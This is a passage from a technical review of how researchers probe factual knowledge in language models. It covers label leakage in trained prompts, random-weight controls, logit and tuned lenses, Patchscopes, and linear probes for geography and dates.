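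One of the paper's examples for that relation is the Chevrolet Impala. Suppose, with made-up counts, that 70 of the 800 training products come from IBM and 30 from Chevrolet, and that the word "Chevrolet" occurs in 25 of the Chevrolet names and none of the IBM names. The classifier adds one to every count, so that a single new word can't reduce a company's score to zero. "Chevrolet" then favours Chevrolet over IBM by about 26 to 1. "Impala" occurs nowhere in the training data and favours neither. IBM's larger share of the products reduces Chevrolet's lead to 26 × 30/70, or about 11 to 1. The classifier therefore gives the correct answer without containing any information about the Impala.

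On "member of", always guessing the most common answer scores 2.2% and Naive Bayes scores 59.6%, apparently because subjects with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. On the two capital relations, Naive Bayes scores only 0.3%, because the answers in the training data hardly ever appear in the test data. These are also the relations where trained prompts do worse than handwritten ones (59.6% for OptiPrompt, 68.0% for the handwritten prompts). Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts elicit capitals well and that those prompts are hard to find by gradient descent. Training the prompt raised accuracy only in the groups of relations where the labels contain usable patterns.

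### Two controls with random weights

A trained prompt doesn't necessarily use these patterns, so Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on two copies of BERT with weights reset to random values. The random-model control resets every weight. The random-embedding control resets only the token vectors and the output matrix, which share the same weights. Both controls use real labels, unlike a control task.

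| Method | Trained BERT (%) | Random embeddings (%) | Random model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

In the random model, the prompt vectors pass through layers of arbitrary weights and still affect the scores at the blank. This effect is enough for gradient descent to find vectors that give "midfielder", for example, the highest score for every subject. Of OptiPrompt's 16.6 points, 15.9 come from giving the most common answer. With random embeddings, about four of the 20.3 points come from other answers, so these prompts must also have used the subjects' names. On "member of", OptiPrompt scored 45.8% with random embeddings.

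The controls probably underestimate how much the prompts learn from labels. When Zhong and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights from the same random starting points, accuracy rose to 25.8% with random embeddings and 21.0% with the random model. On "manufacturer", these two models reached 80.0% and 70.2%, while OptiPrompt did no better than always giving the most common answer. A trained BERT may also make the patterns easier for a prompt to use. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random model, but on the trained one it found prompts for six relations that produce the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for "position held" makes BERT answer "bishop" for every subject in LAMA.

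The overall averages hide large differences between relations.

| Relation | Handwritten prompt (%) | OptiPrompt (%) | OptiPrompt, random model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Position played | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |

OptiPrompt does much better than the handwritten prompt on the positions of sports players, but this is weak evidence that BERT stores those facts, because an untrained BERT does almost as well by always answering "midfielder". For citizenship, the handwritten prompt did miss facts. The prompt is "[X] is ___ citizen", and BERT tends to fill the blank with an adjective such as "Danish", while LAMA's correct answers are names of countries. The labels alone explain only a small part of OptiPrompt's 47.1% on citizenship.

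A fact can be both easy to guess and stored in BERT, so the 32-point difference between 48.6% and 16.6% isn't an estimate of the share of facts that BERT stores.

### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three models gets it right after training on the labels: Naive Bayes, BERT trained from random weights, or BERT trained from random embeddings.

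| Prompt | All (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of the new facts it appeared to discover did not come from BERT. OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt shrinks much less, from 7.4 points on the easy facts to 6.3 on the hard ones, so part of that improvement probably does come from BERT.

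The same reasoning applies to single relations. For players' positions, OptiPrompt gets 99.5% of the 397 easy facts right and 4.3% of the 555 hard ones. For religion, it gets 53.0% of the hard facts right, compared with 1.4% for the handwritten prompt. This is good evidence that the handwritten prompt for religion was a bad one.

A hard fact, though, is only one that three particular models failed to predict, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might predict it from the same labels. Leaving out all the easy facts would also exclude any that BERT stores, and it may store many of them. With handwritten prompts, which used no labels, BERT still got 41.5% of the easy facts right, including that Jan van Krimpen's native language was Dutch. If OptiPrompt gets an easy fact right, the split can't show whether the answer came from the labels, from BERT, or from both.

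The split is better suited to comparing methods, and the random-model control can also help compare models. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with the larger version of BERT and 50.8% with the smaller one. With random weights, the larger version scored slightly lower, 19.3% against 19.9%. The larger version's lead when trained is therefore unlikely to come from learning more from the labels.

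### Labels as a source of overreports

OptiPrompt is in effect a vocabulary projection with a trained input, because it reads its answers from BERT's last layer through BERT's own output matrix. With five input vectors, it trains only 3,840 numbers, while a linear probe that chose among the same 21,000 answers would need about 16 million weights. OptiPrompt still overreports, since it recovers "facts" from an untrained BERT model, which stores none.

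Replacing the probe with the model's own vocabulary doesn't prevent false detections if part of the method is still trained on facts. The facts wrongly detected in the random model come from the training labels, whatever form the trained part takes. A tuned lens is also trained, but only on the model's own outputs.

In their 2023 survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues still considered it unclear whether trained prompts scored better because they retrieved facts better or because information leaked in from the prompts. They recommended that evaluations account for the distribution of answers in the dataset.

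### Guesses that need no labels

Lucky answers can come from patterns in the labels. A model can also pick up the same sort of patterns in its own training, and a handwritten prompt will then bring them out.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT can answer some factual questions by guessing from names. BERT correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they first removed every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla, which eliminated 81% of the questions about manufacturers. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each person's name suggested, and removed the questions where one of its top three guesses was the correct answer. BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2% on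 the full set of questions to 20.2% on those that remained.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked at the frequency of answers instead. They built a new dataset with LAMA's 41 relations but gave every answer within a relation the same number of questions. The larger BERT's accuracy with handwritten prompts dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%. Some of that drop may be because the new dataset's questions are about more obscure places and people. But the distribution of BERT's answers also hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 58% of its answers on LAMA and 52% on the new dataset, where the five most frequent correct answers account for only 8% of the questions.

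Cao and colleagues also found that a prompt can score well because the answers it tends to produce are also common in the dataset. For the relation "work location", the prompt "x used to work in y" scores 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scores 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace, so its higher score can't come from better retrieval of where people worked.

Newer models make such guesses too. Meng and colleagues based their account of how GPT-2 recalls facts on 1,209 facts that the model completes correctly. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that GPT-2 probably completed 510 of them using shortcuts such as names, and that it was unlikely to have memorised 365 of them because their subjects were too obscure. When they asked GPT-2 about people with invented names, about whom it could not have stored any facts, many of its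 answers still stayed the same across at least five wordings of the question. Consistency across wordings is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact when the name suggests an answer.

This kind of guess at least comes from the model. If BERT predicts "Italian" for an Italian-sounding name, it stores an association between such names and the language, but saying that it stores Ceccaldi's native language is still an overreport. A random-model control would not detect this overreport, because randomizing the weights also removes the association. Detecting it requires names that don't hint at the answer, evenly distributed answers or invented subjects.

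### Predicting what a model knows from the text

Many probes predict whether a model has stored a fact, or will answer a question correctly, rather than what the fact is. The text alone can also predict this well, because some subjects are much more famous than others.

In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a predictor that doesn't use the language model's internals. They sampled about 700 true facts from one Wikipedia-derived database and about 1,100 from another, and wrote each as a sentence. They asked a language model whether each sentence was true or false and recorded whether it answered correctly. They used a separate text-embedding model, of the kind that search systems use, to turn each sentence into a vector. They trained a linear layer on 80% of the facts to predict from the vector whether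 the language model had answered correctly.

On the first database, DBP-100k, the best embedding models predicted GPT-4o-mini's results with 91.1% accuracy and GPT-4o's with 88.7%. Always predicting the more common result scored 66.7% and 69.5%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, which narrowed the gap to 91.6% for the best embedding model against 83.1% for the more common result. On the second database, the best accuracy for GPT-4o was 60.3%, compared with 51.2% for the more common result. For Llama 3.3 70B, all the embedding models were close to chance.

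The accuracies may be misleading. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBP-100k, five of the predictors have exactly the same accuracy, 73.45%, although their AUC ranges from 0.51 to 0.65. That would happen if all five gave the same answer for every fact. AUC is a safer measure, and the best embedding model still reached 0.81, while a probe on Llama's own hidden states reached only 0.61. With about 560 training facts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, so the hidden states may contain more than this probe learned. Even so, a hidden-state probe with an AUC of 0.75 on these facts would look impressive without the embedding model for comparison.

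Whether such an embedding is a fair baseline depends on the claim. The two best ones are built on Mistral 7B, a language model that itself stores many facts. If a researcher claims that a probe has found a town's country in a model, a random-model control is the better test, because the embedding, like fastText vectors, may also contain that fact. But the embedding is the right baseline for a claim that the probe detects this particular model's knowledge, because it is computed without that model.

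A weak text baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with classifiers given the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. The hidden states beat a word-count classifier by 0.118 in AUC, but they did not beat a fine-tuned language model given the same text. On one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the item's identity alone was enough to predict Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.98.

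Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, turns this into a rule for scoring probes. He trains four classifiers on features of the question, including its words, subject area and expected difficulty. The probe's score is the number of points by which its best layer beats the best of these classifiers. He warns that a gain of a point or two means nothing, because the probe's result is the best of 29 layers, while the text result is the best of only four classifiers.

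On Kazei's own questions, the hidden states of Qwen3 1.7B added at most 3 points when predicting correct answers, which is within the noise. On PopQA, a larger set of factual questions, they added 4.4 points, while those of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its lead over the most common label when he trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Patterns in the wording of a single dataset would be unlikely to carry over that well.

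## Models whose intermediate layers the logit lens cannot read

The logit lens needs no labels, so labels cannot leak facts into its results. On some models, however, its output makes no sense until the last layers, even when the model goes on to give a good answer. A later method, the tuned lens, corrects much of this, but it requires training, so we have to check what it learns.

### Early guesses in GPT-2

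For the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the lens to GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the network the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" only at later ones.

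The post gives two reasons why the middle layers might use the same coordinates as the output. One is the running sum, and the other is that training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the lens will work on another model.

nostalgebraist also expected hidden states to contain information that scores over tokens cannot show, and one of the post's examples fits this. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have had access to the word earlier, perhaps through the hidden states at the first "plasma", where the lens ranked it unusually high.

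### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Running each hidden state through the model's last layer before the output step helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that even with this extra step, the lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B. A search for "Paris" at layer 15 would therefore probably have failed, whether or not the model stored the fact.

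The lens failed differently on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, both from 2022. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the current input token, which almost never happened on GPT-2. Repeating the input could also make the lens overreport stored facts. If the answer is part of the subject's name, as with the maker of the Fiat Multipla, the lens may show "Fiat" even if the model has not recalled the maker.

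Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens favours some tokens whatever the input. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the model's final output, $p(v)$, and once for the lens at layer $\ell$, $q_\ell(v)$. The bias is the divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

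At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. The lens typically gave a token 16 to 32 times less probability on average than the model did, while giving other tokens far too much. For comparison, the final outputs of EleutherAI's Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Token bias also affects GPT-2, where the lens works fairly well. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the constant the output step adds to each token's score correlated with the logarithm of the token's frequency in text (r = 0.656). Subtracting this constant dropped the target token from rank 43 to rank 910 at layer 0, so the target had ranked 43rd largely because it is a common token. If "Paris" appears at rank 43, checking its rank for prompts about Italy or an unrelated topic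 would help show whether it ranks that high regardless of the prompt.

### What the lens leaves out

Every layer after $\ell$ adds something to the hidden state. If $F_k$ is the addition from layer $k$ and $L$ is the last layer, the model's real output scores are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

The logit lens replaces the sum of the later layers' updates with zero. This introduces little error if those layers only make small refinements, but it can fail in three ways.

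The later layers may add roughly the same vector for every input. The model comes to rely on this vector, and an intermediate state without it is unlike the output step's normal input. Adding the average of this vector to the intermediate state would solve this problem.

The layers may also use different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B. Layer 4 introduced two dimensions that varied so much that they obscured the rest. With those two removed, the covariance changed smoothly with depth, and layers further apart were less alike. In several models the last layer also differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the last. A suitable matrix can convert one layer's coordinates to another's.

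Finally, a later feed-forward layer may have to transform the information before it points towards the answer token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) observes that this step is non-linear, so neither an added constant nor a matrix can reproduce it. A tuned lens can therefore still miss the information.

### Training the tuned lens

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and then apply the logit lens to the result:

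$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The language model and its unembedding matrix stay fixed. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at the same token. This divergence has the same formula as bias, but is calculated for each prediction separately instead of from averages over the whole sample.

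The toy model from the first section shows how this works. Take version two, where the France state is (0, 1, 2), with a later layer that adds the third number to the first. The logit lens is then 0.93 bits away from the final distribution. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the state into (2, 1, 2), which gives "Paris" the highest score and reduces the divergence to zero. For Italy, the same matrix gives (−2, 1, −2) and "Rome".

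Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained the lens on text that the model's developers had set aside for validation. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used the validation part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. The lens's matrix for one layer of the largest GPT-2 has about 2.6 million weights (1,600 × 1,600). Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix for each layer, each with 80 million weights, took much longer and often gave worse predictions.

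The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, when tested on 16.4 million tokens of text not used to train it. Perplexity, the main measure, is 20 if a method's predictions of the next token are as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens also removed most of the logit lens's bias towards particular tokens.

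Another test used the layer at which the lens's top prediction stops changing. If a question is easy, the prediction should settle at an early layer, and the model should learn the answer early in training. On Pythia 12B, the tuned lens's settling layer tracked the order in which the model learned the answers better than the logit lens's on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of those tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

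These are all results on models from 2019 to 2023, with at most 20 billion parameters.

### What the training costs

Belrose and colleagues could train tuned lenses for every layer of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it. But each new family of models needs its own lenses. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared the logit lens with the tuned lens but had to leave out Gemma and Qwen because nobody had published tuned lenses for them.

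The larger drawback is that the tuned lens can output a fact the model has not retrieved by that layer. Belrose and colleagues argue that the lens has no incentive to learn more than the model has, because it never receives a researcher's labels. But its training does reward predicting the final output by any means available to a matrix. If a state at layer 10 encodes only that the text is about France, and the model often ends up writing "Paris" after such states, the lens can learn to turn "France" into "Paris" at layer 10. The model may not retrieve the capital until layer 20, or may have written "Paris" only because the training text had already mentioned it.

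Two papers from late 2026 give evidence that the tuned lens shows final answers too early. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer when it should show that step. Barez and colleagues add that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. Both papers rely on work by Gurnee and colleagues, who proposed the Jacobian lens partly for this reason, so they are not independent evidence.

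Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features that the model ignores. They found the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens correlated with its influence on the model at 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens but barely affected the model, so the lens was not relying on such features. However, this test would not detect a lens that derives a fact before the model does. The direction for "France" would pass even if the lens turned it into "Paris" ten layers too early.

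Conversely, the tuned lens may drop information. In version two of the toy model, if no later layer uses the third number, the final output is identical for France and Italy, and the logit lens already matches it perfectly. Training has nothing to correct, so the tuned lens cannot tell the countries apart, although a probe still can.

A lens can recover some information from intermediate layers that is missing from the model's output. Belrose and colleagues gave models several worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens was most accurate at a fairly early layer, and accuracy fell to chance at the final layer. The earlier layers apparently encoded something about the right answer before later layers shifted the output toward the pattern in the wrong examples.

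*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The models read sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known exactly. Tuned lenses at intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the models' own final outputs did, even though the lenses were trained only on those outputs. The paper suggests that the later layers shift the predictions toward patterns learned from ordinary text.

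The tuned lens's training loss is an average over many texts, so the lens keeps whatever usually helps to predict the output, even if later layers override it for a particular prompt. Training does not push it to keep information that the output never uses, and neither experiment tested whether it does. The tuned lens could therefore reveal a capital that the model retrieves but then fails to output, but it is less suitable for detecting a fact that the model stores and hardly ever expresses.

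### How much the correction matters on recent models

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "In Germany, people speak". An answer counted as correct only if the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. On Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens got nothing right in the first 16 layers. At layer 22 it scored 26.0%, while a tuned lens trained on 100 million tokens of web text scored 69.8%.

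Gemma answers only 60.1% of these prompts correctly, so the tuned lens at layer 22 is more accurate than the model. Some of the extra correct answers may be facts that Gemma retrieved but did not output, perhaps because "Japan is located in" has other sensible continuations besides "Asia". Others may arise because the lens maps a country to the words that usually follow its name. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

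Billa's other large improvement is less informative. At layer 27 of a small Qwen model, accuracy on the same prompts rose from 0.2% with the logit lens to 57.6% with the tuned lens. But layer 27 is the last layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output step and should reproduce its answers. Billa attributes the low score to a mismatch in normalisation. Some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, so the logit lens probably distorted it by normalising it again, in which case the tuned lens was correcting a measurement error.

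The tuned lens was also a poor guide to where an intervention would work. Billa added vectors to the hidden state to push the model towards a chosen answer, and compared the effect at the layer where each lens read the answer best with the effect at the best layer for intervening. The logit lens's layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best effect on four of five kinds of prompt, but failed on factual prompts, where the tuned lens found the best layer. The tuned lens's layer achieved 8% of the best effect on analogies and had a slightly negative effect on arithmetic.

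Several other comparisons found almost no difference between the lenses. Liu and colleagues used each lens to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. For Llama 3 8B, the AUC was 0.790 with the logit lens and 0.782 with the tuned lens, and the gap was just as small for two Llama 2 models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other in an exploratory analysis of yes/no questions without significantly changing its results. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the states that language models compute for parts of an image. The tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of these states interpretable than the logit lens did for one pair of models, but it did worse for the other three pairs.

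These results are consistent with the large improvement on Gemma's factual prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on lens features from all layers, including each token's rank and the overall uncertainty. Such a classifier can learn to correct for a constant bias, and the most useful features came from the final layer, where the two lenses should agree. The correction matters more to someone who checks whether "Paris" ranks first at a middle layer.

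### Agreement between lenses, and Patchscopes

The closest agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens comes from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied when a model settles on an answer during its written reasoning. After each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as having settled if that probability was above 0.3. They repeated this with a tuned lens on four combinations of model and benchmark, and the results matched in 99.2% to 100% of cases.

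Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens introduces no systematic bias, but their design cannot support this. They trained the tuned lens on only 30 problems, although a matrix for one layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 12.8 million weights. If training started from the identity matrix, as usual, the tuned lens may have barely differed from the logit lens. The yes/no verdict also hides most differences, since a change from 0.01 to 0.25 counts as agreement. Two lenses would also agree often if both nearly always returned a no. In Llama 3.1 8B, over 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13% of the layers, so we would expect a no from either lens at most depths.

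They also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. Patchscopes copies a hidden state into a second run of the model, with a prompt to describe the state's content in words. The remaining layers then process the state, so the method can use non-linear steps that no lens can reproduce.

| Verdict | Middle layers (%) | Final layer (%) |
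|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Only Patchscopes detects the answer | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| Only the logit lens detects the answer | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The middle layers' use of different coordinates may not explain much of the 24.4% gap. The gap is almost the same at the final layer, where the coordinates are correct by definition and the logit lens matched the model's actual output token more than 99% of the time, so different coordinates cannot explain it there.

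More likely, the two methods measure different things. The logit lens tests whether the model is about to write the answer. Patchscopes gives the model a new prompt and more layers of computation, which may bring out an answer that the hidden state contains but that doesn't belong in the next word. The extra computation may also produce an answer that the state did not contain. If we copy a state that represents only "France" into a prompt about capitals, the later layers can retrieve "Paris" themselves. That result would still be good evidence that the model's weights store the fact, but it would overstate what the hidden state contained.

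The 0.0% in the table also doesn't show that the logit lens is reliable when it detects an answer in the middle layers, because a lens that never detected anything there would get the same figure. All these results concern answers to reasoning problems, which a model usually has to work out, so they give little indication of how often either method would miss a stored fact.

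## Coordinates, dates and long names: facts that no single token expresses

A tuned lens can correct for a middle layer's coordinate system, but it still only produces scores for tokens, and some facts can't be expressed by a single token. For example, no token stands for 48.86, the latitude of Paris. A linear probe can still estimate the latitude of most places from the hidden state at the place's name.

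### A map from a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, worked mainly with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They passed each name through the model, usually with no other text, and saved the hidden state at the name's last token. For each layer they then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

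Each row of $A$ is one hidden state, each row of $Y$ holds the latitude and longitude (or the date), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation explained, for names outside the training data.

| Dataset | Names | $R^2$, Llama 2 7B | $R^2$, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
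| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised $R^2$ by at most 0.02 and lowered it in half of the 18 comparisons. The worldwide probe was trained on over 30,000 places, far too many for a linear probe reading 4,096 activations from the 7B model to fit arbitrary labels.

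The logit lens is of little use here because the hidden state at "Paris" helps to predict the next word, which is rarely a latitude. A prompt such as "The latitude of Paris is" would lead to a number, but Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time. The lens could at best show "4", which is also the first digit for Madrid (40.4), New York (40.7) and Bogotá (4.7). Beijing (39.9) is only half a degree from Madrid in latitude but starts with a different token, whereas that difference would be a small error in a regression.

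The probe also works without a prompt that asks for the fact. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name barely changed $R^2$, although putting ten random tokens there lowered it.

### Whether the labels supply the map

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection to their result themselves. Suppose the hidden state at "Lyon" says only that Lyon is in France, and that each country $c$ has its own direction $u_c$, at right angles to the others. A probe with the weights

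$$w = \sum_c \mathrm{latitude}_c \, u_c$$

then places every French town at about 46 degrees north, which is nearly right for Lyon. The model has stored (Lyon, country, France), but the probe has learned from its labels where France is. It would be an overreport to say that the model stores Lyon's latitude.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could also have features for larger regions. A feature for Western Europe would put France near Belgium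 even if the probe had not been trained on any French towns.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, held out entire continents from probe training. On those continents, probes on every representation he tried did worse than always predicting the average. For Llama 2 7B, $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has almost no training examples at those longitudes.

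He also calculated that placing each town at the average position of its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes achieved. A high $R^2$ on world places therefore doesn't show whether a model has a map or only knows which country each town is in.

Barenholtz then replaced the language model with fixed word vectors, such as those from GloVe, which assigns each word one vector learned from the words that occur near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

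| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Barenholtz emphasises that the article vectors match Pythia on $R^2$. But Pythia's median error is less than half as large, so Pythia is more accurate for a typical place.

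Like fastText, these vectors come from text about the places, so the comparison shows that word associations can contain much of the same information. This is a problem for the claim that a language model builds a map of the world. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the model's weights store roughly where places are, because it doesn't show that the probe's labels supplied the information.

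Barenholtz also argues that all the representations order places poorly within countries, but one of his own analyses weakens this argument. He removed from Llama's hidden states everything a linear map could predict from the country, and $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. But a new probe, trained on what was left, ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the hidden states contain more than country membership. The ordinary probe probably does worse because about 96% of the variation lies between countries, so its training mostly rewards getting the country right. Some of the within-country information may come from the names, because about a quarter of them include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

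Probes for dates generalize better to data left out of training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole centuries of historical figures, the error for Llama 2 70B rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Barenholtz left out longer periods, and the probe on Llama 2 7B still had an $R^2$ of 0.19, while those on the article vectors and both sets of word vectors he tested fell below zero. The Llama probe could fill a gap between periods it had seen, but it extrapolated badly. Its median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, compared with 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814.

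There is also a theoretical reason to expect some of this order to exist before anyone trains a probe. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. For years, they assume that this depends only on the gap between them, apart from how common each word is:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(|x_i - x_j|)$$

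Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, $P_i$ is how common word $i$ is, and $x_i$ is its year. The paper proves that word vectors learned from such counts vary as waves along the timeline. A linear probe can use the slow waves to find the rough date and the faster ones to refine it. The paper also reports the predicted shapes in both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and large language models. If this is right, the probe mainly learns from the labels how to convert an existing order into years.

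*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. It subtracts the embeddings of a few late examples from those of a few early ones and ranks everything else along the resulting direction. The paper reports meaningful orderings in time and space, which the method could hardly have learned from so few examples. However, some of the material is presidential speeches, which mention the events of their year, so the method could order them even if the model hadn't stored their dates.

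*there is a globe in your llm*, an informal replication on Llama 3 8B, found an average error of 535 miles on test places. It had first excluded about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country for them. If the probe relies heavily on the country, excluding them makes the map look more accurate than it is.

Evidence that models use this information also mostly concerns large regions. *More than Correlation* (2023) made the location information in hidden states more or less precise, and the model became better or worse at predicting words such as a city's country. Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions. For one neuron, "Europe" was the correct next token in five of the ten contexts where prediction worsened most. Countries and continents often have their own tokens, so with a prompt like "Lyon is a city in", a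 lens could show a good part of what the probe detects, but it would miss the finer position within the country.

### Names that share a first token

Long names cause a similar problem, even though every part of the name has a token. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in Barenholtz's data into several tokens. LAMA avoids this by allowing only single-token answers, so it doesn't test longer names. The usual alternative is to look for the first token of the right answer.

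Suppose we use the lens to check whether a model stores San José as the capital of Costa Rica, and "San" ranks first. The model may be about to write "San Salvador", the capital of El Salvador, so counting "San" as correct could overreport what the model stores. The problem is worse for an answer like "The Hague", since "The" can rank high in almost any context. But if we accept only complete names, the lens will miss every capital that takes more than one token. A trained probe has neither problem, because it has one row for each answer on its list, however long the name.

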